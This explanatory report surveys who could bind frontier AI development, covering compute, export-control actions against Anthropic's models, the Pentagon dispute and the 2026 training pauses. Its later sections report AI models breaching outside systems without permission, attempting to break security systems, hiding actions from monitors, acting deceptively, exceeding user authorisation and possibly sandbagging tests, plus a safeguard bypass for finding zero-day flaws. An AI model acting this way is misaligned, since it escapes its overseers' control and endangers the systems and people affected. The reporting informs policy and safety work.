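# Who could bind frontier AI development: the governments, companies and officials with the power and the incentive to act

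## What it takes to bind frontier AI development

Frontier AI development means training AI models at or near the highest current capability. A company or state project that does this is a frontier developer. As of late 2026, about a dozen American and Chinese companies could plausibly be called frontier developers, and they mostly set their own pace. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, builds on that letter.

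Pacing means deliberately controlling when developers build AI systems above a given capability. A company can pace itself, but binding it means imposing a limit that it cannot drop at will because someone else can enforce it. Very few actors can do that, partly because of the inputs needed to build a model.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that start as random values. In training, chips run text and other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the correct continuation, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests.

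All this takes compute, which means both the specialised chips and data centres that do the work and the amount of calculation they do. Engineers measure that amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, that one frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for training. Only a few factories can make the best GPUs, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. A step in the chip supply chain that one or a few firms control is called a chokepoint.

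Most of the finished chips are in a small number of very large data centres, and most are in the United States, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff are scarce too. Barnett thinks so few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

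*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would together spend about $764 billion in 2026, chiefly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These figures are second-hand, from a market-commentary site, so only the rough proportion deserves much weight. The projection does not include OpenAI and Anthropic, but they rent much of their computing from companies it does include, and those companies could constrain them as well as regulators could.

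### Training and inference

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The two differ enormously in cost.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Inference takes about 2 × N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training does the same and then works backwards through the model to find the correction for each weight, which takes about another 4 × N operations per token. Training therefore takes about as much computation as generating 3 × D tokens, whatever the value of N. With 20 trillion training tokens, an invented but realistic figure, that is 60 trillion tokens, or 60 billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

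Developers spread a training run over tens of thousands of chips so that it finishes in months rather than decades. Running a single copy of the trained model takes far less hardware. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a cluster of a few GPUs. Even less hardware can be enough. Willison (2025), a software developer who keeps a weblog on AI, reported that another developer had run Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on two Apple desktop computers. The file took up 658 gigabytes, and the model produced about 15 tokens a second.

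Models have grown since. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At the same four bits per parameter, its weights take up at least 1.5 terabytes, which still fits on a small cluster. Serving millions of customers at once, however, takes whole data centres, so a limit on compute can badly hurt a company's business without taking the model away from anyone who holds a copy.

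Kimi K2 Thinking was an open-weight model, meaning that its developer had published the trained parameters for others to run and modify. To stop people using such a model, a government would have to watch every small computing cluster in the world. Keeping the weights private only partly solves the problem, because ordinary training scatters copies of a model over many chips and saves checkpoints along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, as even a developer that had erased every copy could not prove it to a rival state. Barnett also worries that models capable of AI research could produce better training methods through inference alone.

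For these reasons, it is easiest to step in before training begins. Barnett's plan would therefore have states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation measured in FLOP. The institute favours this plan because it wants governments to keep the option of a halt. States would also gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, where hardware checks could distinguish training from inference. People could keep using existing models.

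Barnett acknowledges that the threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, because less compute is needed to reach a given capability. The amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, according to published estimates. After two years, it would be between a ninth and 1/3,600 of its original level, and at the high end of the estimates an unchanged threshold would restrict very little. Barnett concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on some research as well.

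### Who the frontier developers are

The table lists the companies that a binding limit would have to cover, each with a prominent recent model. Most of the names come from two surveys, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Developer | Country | Prominent model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 |
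| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | US | Grok 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| ByteDance | China | Seed family |

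The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the top American score as 65, for Claude Fable 5.2, and the top Chinese score as 47, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

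The gap is smaller on other measures. In the ranking that IT之家 reports, where users vote blind for the answer they prefer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, the best Chinese model has 1,488, and Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth. But users' preferences among chat answers are weak evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network or do research, the abilities that make people want limits. The Intelligence Index is a better guide here, though it too covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies may have stronger ones running internally.

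A developer 18 points behind belongs on the list if the limit is meant to last. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says its audience should expect whatever worries them about American AI today to come from China about six months later. A limit that covered only the five American companies would leave seven others progressing toward the same capabilities, perhaps more slowly.

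The table lists no state projects, but it reflects only what is publicly known. Barnett points out that governments unwilling to open military data centres to inspectors may be just as unwilling to open classified research programmes, so a state without such a programme would find it hard to convince others that it has none.

### Limits on development and limits on release

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin, they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some of its enterprise customers. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Both companies were limiting the release of models they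 had already trained, and neither decision stopped them from training more.

*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also distinguishes delaying a model's release from slowing its development. It argues that holding back a finished model for safety tests "isn't pacing", because capabilities keep growing at the same speed inside the company. Release limits can still affect development elsewhere. Chinese developers learn a good deal from public American models, so ChinaTalk estimates that a six-month delay would deprive them of roughly six months of new material.

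A limit on development has to restrict something that goes into the model. AI Futures Project describes several ways to do this, but it calls them all tentative and says most are the product of about a week's work. One is to regulate how a company divides its compute. The government might require the company to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring 100% for outside customers would pause development while letting the company keep earning money from its existing models.

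A limit of this kind has to anticipate many ways around it. A company could have a friendly outside firm generate training data through its public service and then buy the data back, so the proposal forbids buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data. The company could also pass off capability research as safety research, and a regulator would have trouble telling them apart. Requiring the company to publish nearly everything it does with the safety share would remove most of the reason to cheat, because its competitors would get any capability gain too.

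Another option restricts the tools instead of the budget. Companies could use an AI model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under either option, auditors with deep access to the company would check compliance.

Most of the powers used so far affect only the release of models. This is unsurprising, since release is public and is when existing laws on sales, contracts and exports apply to a model. For example, the US Commerce Department can send an "is-informed" letter telling one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. If that item is a finished model, the letter limits who can get it, but the developer can still build a better one. A letter covering a chip can limit development, because the foreign buyer may have wanted the chip for training.

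### Pledges, binding limits and vetoes

The restrictions on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber were also each chosen by the company itself, which could lift them. A restriction is just a pledge if the company would face nothing worse than bad press for dropping it.

Pledges can still do some good. AI Futures Project thinks that companies could slow down step by step, each watching the others, if they trusted the same outside risk assessments. It compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better by cooperating and each is tempted to cheat, but the prospect of later rounds can keep them honest. It calls the arrangement very fragile, because one defector is enough to send everyone back to racing.

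Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, strengthens a pledge but doesn't make it binding. An auditor inside a company can see a forbidden training run begin, but can only report it unless somebody can stop the run or punish the company. Barnett says that under any agreement between states, violators must expect both to be detected and to face consequences.

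The ability to impose a limit is also different from the ability to prevent one. A veto holder is an actor whose refusal is enough to stop an agreement or a law, whether or not it could impose one. Beijing could sink a joint treaty on AI by declining to sign, but this gives it no means of slowing OpenAI. According to AI Futures Project, Washington can impose pacing on American companies without another government's consent, perhaps with help from Congress, whereas an international agreement needs the consent of at least one more party. Each added party extends the decision's reach, meaning the set of frontier projects it covers, but also adds a veto holder.

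The minimum coalition is the smallest set of actors whose joint decision would bind every frontier project. Barnett suggests it is the United States and China, each bringing its allies along.

### Five questions for any candidate

Anyone who might bind frontier development, from a head of state to a chip supplier, has to get past the same five questions.

1. Power: what can the actor actually do, and does it touch development or only release?
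2. Reach: which frontier projects does the decision cover?
3. Enforcement: can the actor make it stick against a developer that resists or hides?
4. Durability: will the decision survive lawsuits, elections and a change of mind?
5. Incentive: do the people who decide want to act?

Suppose the mayor of a small American town has authority over the town's electric utility, and the utility's largest customer is a data centre where a frontier developer is training its next model. The mayor has read about the risks of frontier AI and orders the utility to cut the data centre's power.

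The power to cut off a data center's electricity directly affects AI development, which most national governments have not achieved. A shutdown also looks easy to enforce, because training stops within seconds unless the site has its own generators, and anyone can see whether the site has electricity.

The plan fails on reach because the developer loads its latest saved checkpoint at another site and carries on. If it has no spare capacity, it may lose some months to competitors whose power is still on. The plan is also weak on durability, because the company's lawyers ask a court for an emergency order the same afternoon, the state legislature can overrule the town, and the mayor has to face voters at the next election.

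Most mayors would never order their town's data centre to shut down, because it pays a large share of the town's taxes. The town would bear nearly the whole cost of the shutdown, while any benefit would go to the world at large. A mayor whose residents are furious about their electricity bills might give the order, but the developer can settle that grievance by building its own power plant. The mayor would then lose the motive to act, along with control over the data centre's electricity.

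A group of mayors could bind frontier AI development only if it included the mayor of every town with enough chips for a frontier training run, in China as well as in the United States. Any one of them could wreck the plan by staying out, and would probably be offered strong incentives to do so.

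## The US executive: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Federal law covers all five American frontier developers wherever they put their data centres, so a US president can reach them much more easily than a group of mayors can. In June 2026 Donald Trump's administration used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. National Law Review, a legal news site, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

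### From 2 June to 30 June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Developers could choose whether to let federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The order stated that it created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

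A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. There was also a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, as there was with the later 5.2 models. Fable 5's extra safeguards were supposed to keep Mythos 5's hacking abilities away from ordinary users.

An American company then contacted senior government officials because it was worried that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to public reports cited by the law firm Mayer Brown in an analysis on Mondaq. The analysis does not name the company. With this workaround, a user could have Fable 5 look for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and write code to exploit them.

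Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter on Friday 12 June. It arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

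On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, so Anthropic could again supply the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the safer version, which remained unavailable to everyone for a few more days while some users had the more dangerous Mythos 5. This makes some sense because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

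### The evidence and the objections

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company told reporters that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the company's description of the bypass, in which a user asks Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it.

Programmers make that kind of request all the time. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and finding flaws is also a large part of an attacker's work. Anthropic and the officials may have been describing the same behaviour and disagreeing about how much it mattered. Outsiders had little evidence to judge by, because the government's letter contained none and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem.

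Anthropic also argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would force every frontier developer to stop releasing new models. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts.

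Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar view. He accepted that officials must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but he wanted clear rules for every company and protection against "impulse and political favoritism". He had some reason to worry, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a different order.

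### Two legal grounds and a new kind of export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

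The bureau can send such a letter without first publishing a draft rule and waiting for comments. It sent one to the chip designer Nvidia in August 2022, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo that the Institute for Law & AI published around 2024. That letter covered shipments of physical chips to China and Russia, and nobody doubted that those shipments were exports.

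To apply the rules to Fable 5, Commerce had to treat the model itself as a controlled technology and a customer's access to it as an export. Mayer Brown considers both steps new. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 had covered model weights, though the Trump administration declined to enforce it. A customer who sends Claude a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay in the data centre. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau authority over remote access, which would have little point if the bureau already had that authority.

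Lutnick's letter had other weaknesses. Under the statute, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. Section 744.22 is tied to specific countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Mayer Brown concedes that the fear of foreign intelligence services using these models had a basis in the public record, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

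Anthropic complied without waiting for a court ruling. Because the restrictions are no longer in effect, courts may never decide whether Commerce had the power it claimed, and a future commerce secretary could issue a similar order.

### Why the letter left training alone

Training a model in an American data centre is not in itself an export, so Anthropic could have started a larger training run on the evening of 12 June. It also kept the weights of both models, and its American staff could still use them for research. By November it had released Fable 5.2.

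The ban on access for foreign employees came closest to restricting development. Under the export rules, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If Commerce applied this to a developer's training code, the company would have to keep its foreign researchers away from their own work until they had licences. Because researchers are so scarce, that could slow a project badly. It would be a crude method, since the effect would depend on the nationalities of the staff. The exemption for Anthropic's employees on 26 June suggests that Commerce was not trying to slow the company's research.

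Export law is also weak against open-weight models. The rules generally exempt published software, on the reasoning that anyone can already get it. If Commerce tried to stop an American company from publishing weights, the company could argue that the First Amendment protects them as speech. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. *Existing Authorities* says weights may deserve less protection than ordinary source code because they tell a computer what to do but mean nothing to a human reader. The courts have not settled the matter.

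### Permission to release

The letter also affected other companies' behavior. On 26 June OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president created the kind of system his 2 June order had ruled out. Though a persistent critic of Trump, the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that no statute sets the terms. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models and then declined to publish it. A president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured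 competitor release its own, and the public might never learn why.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen the government take Anthropic's best product off the market. The system covers only the release of models. It lasts only as long as companies believe the threat, and the same officials could drop it overnight without repealing anything.

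### Other powers a president might use

A president who wanted to restrict training without going back to Congress would need a different statute. *Existing Authorities* lists about a dozen candidates and warns that some are far-fetched. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) addresses a narrower question and concludes that a president probably could not force developers to submit their models for testing before release.

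The Defense Production Act is the most promising of these laws. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the government could make private industry produce what it needed in an emergency. Under Title I, the president can require companies to prioritise certain contracts, and can "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence. On an aggressive reading, he could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order a developer that failed them to work on something else first. The Act defines national defence very broadly. Under official guidance, the government can use these powers against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, and people worry that frontier models could contribute to all three.

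Past use of the Act gives little support to this reading. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic the government used its power over contracts to get masks and ventilators made faster, but ordering a company to produce more is very different from ordering it to stop. In 2023 Joe Biden relied on Title VII, which covers information-gathering, to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Republicans and industry groups questioned whether even this mild use was legal, and Trump rescinded the order in 2025. *Existing Authorities* finds the public arguments against Biden's order weak, while Ball and Frazier doubt that the Act would support compulsory testing. The Act also lapses unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal was due to run out in September 2025, though Ball and Frazier still discussed the Act's powers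 as current law in May 2026.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or a foreign national. By the memo's count, it was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies since 1976. A president could use it to make a developer pass safety tests before selling a model abroad, or to restrict foreigners who rent American data centres for training. But the emergency must originate at least in substantial part outside the country, and the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights. An American company that trains a model at home on chips it already owns may not be making any foreign transaction that the president could prohibit.

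The most drastic provision is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or seize devices that emit radio waves between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Computers emit radio waves, so this could arguably cover most data centres and let a president shut them down directly. But no president has used the provision, and a judge would have to accept that a data centre counts as a navigational aid.

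The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and in several settlements it has made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data. It could try to argue that careless AI development is an unfair practice, but it would have to show a likely injury to consumers and proceed one company at a time. Commentators cited in the memo consider this an awkward way to deal with national security.

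A president's legal authority is strongest when he acts as a customer. Courts let him attach conditions to federal contracts that are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing, and they apply that test leniently. A contract could require a developer to follow certain practices during training, or to have an outside expert certify a large model before release. A developer that disliked the terms could give up its federal business. The memo therefore suggests also forbidding contractors to deal with any company that breaks the rules, so that a developer that broke them would lose much of corporate America as customers, as well as the government. The memo calls this novel and aggressive but says it would probably survive in court.

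### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The Pentagon has already used its contractors to pressure Anthropic, but it did so to remove a limit on how it could use the company's models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts how the two later fell out over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

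On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign threats. The label allows the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Trump also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits. It won one and lost the other. The statutes differ in whom they treat as a threat, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the same kind of risk from "any person".

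In late August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under section 3252. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge also found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

The majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear losing lives if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. They also excused the department for skipping a procedure the statute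 requires, calling this a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 Act as also requiring malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force, since the government needed only one win (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

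Anthropic loses customers because of the label, but the label doesn't restrict its training. If the ruling stands, a later administration might use the same statute to exclude a developer whose models it considered unsafe. For now, other developers have seen the government punish a company for insisting on limits, which gives them a reason not to insist on their own.

### What an order on training would have to say

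Lutnick's letter only had to name two products and the people who could not have them. An order on training would have to describe an activity that happens inside a company, where outsiders mostly can't see it, and cover models the company never intends to sell.

AI Futures Project believes that the US government could impose pacing with essentially no further preparation. This is more optimistic than the lawyers' view of the president's powers. The project would start with the pause described earlier, in which all compute goes to outside customers, because that would be fairly easy to check. Companies would still get better at running their models cheaply, and they might stockpile training data before the pause began.

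Minimum shares of compute would then replace the pause. An imaginary company with a million GPUs that had to keep 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research would have 50,000 left for making its models more capable. By Barnett's estimate, that might still be enough to train a frontier model. The company would have far fewer chips for experiments, so progress would slow but not stop. If the company doubled its fleet the following year, the same rule would leave it 100,000 GPUs for capability work.

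An order with fixed shares would therefore need regular adjustment. AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of each company's best internal models and tighten or relax the shares accordingly. A company might respond by training its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. The group would also start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it, and raise the share once the publication rules worked.

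The government could instead limit which models companies use in their own AI research. The nine-month rule described earlier would have little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but it would hold companies back more as progress sped up. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up AI research might accept such a rule, since they would expect it to hinder companies very little. Auditors would have to examine what a model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

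AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk itself. Several outside assessors, each with an employee's access to the company, would estimate the chance that its work leads to an existential catastrophe over a given period. The government might then require every company to stay below 1% a month. To illustrate where such a number could come from, the group imagines a transition to far more capable AI that would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%, which is close to that target.

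This is far more risk than any other industry is permitted. The group notes that the Federal Aviation Administration's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. It also thinks companies might find even 1% a month extremely hard to achieve.

A risk limit would depend on the assessors' judgement, and companies would lobby them hard. AI Futures Project also warns that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of compute is harder to abuse because it applies to every company in the same way. This administration's treatment of Anthropic makes that a strong argument for starting with compute.

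The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient to detect violations if the order's penalties were harsh enough, though it would still prefer auditors. A government agency with the power to enter the company without its consent might require an act of Congress.

No American order would bind Chinese developers. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. On these figures, a president acting alone could hold American companies back for about a year before coming under heavy pressure to let them speed up again.

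### The officials who would decide

Very few people would have to agree to an order like this. Lutnick can restrict exports with a letter, and Hegseth can exclude a supplier from Pentagon contracts, but Trump can dismiss either of them. Trump also holds the emergency powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, is part of Lutnick's department. Developers give it their models voluntarily, and it cannot stop a training run.

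On 4 October, days after six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

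The force has 120 days to deliver a report, which would be due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. The report will cover subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. "Standards for advanced models" could include a limit on training, but nothing in the reported charter calls for one.

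Trump has given national security as his reason for examining models before release, and the June letter cited it too. He opposes limits on grounds of competition. He has promised to do whatever it takes to lead the world in AI, he campaigned against Biden's order as a hindrance to innovation, and he has said that regulation should not stifle development. Clayton apparently agrees. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

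These motives favour the kind of action the administration took in June. Keeping a dangerous model away from foreigners serves both security and the American lead, whereas slowing American training would put that lead at risk. The Justice Department took the same approach in November when it set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign misuse and fraud. Novak reported in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the announcement came two days after Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. The new majorities take their seats in January, about a month before Clayton's report is due.

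## Single companies: the 2026 training pauses and who could order them

Lutnick's letter did not restrict what Anthropic could train. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their training without a government order. The pauses followed the discovery that models in testing or training had got into outside computer systems without permission.

Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The model works inside an environment, which is software that sets the task, supplies tools and scores the result. Because the model can run code at this stage, one that is good at hacking can do damage long before its developer releases it, and withholding the release does not reduce that danger.

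### OpenAI's pauses

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs software in separate compartments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

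That announcement, on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week halt to RL on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. The largest planned RL run was still on hold then. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Even if the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, it lasted less than six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and paid products continued.

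OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might be the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development. A White House official said the company had volunteered this information, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

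On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that its new safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. In one of OpenAI's tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards sufficient itself.

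A further incident on 20 September led to a wider pause of RL training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. Both resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so the public had no confirmation for three weeks that the pause was over.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems. It had left a few internet connections open for tasks such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without internet access, which it intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate.

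Two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that either organisation could have delayed the restart.

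On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what a user had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." A spokesperson promised that other models would come out soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company carried on developing its next model, and by late November it had GPT-6.2 Astra.

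### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most RL had resumed by 31 August. Some risky environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting an updated classifier that detects and blocks models' escape attempts. Anthropic had also stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and had briefly stopped its own.

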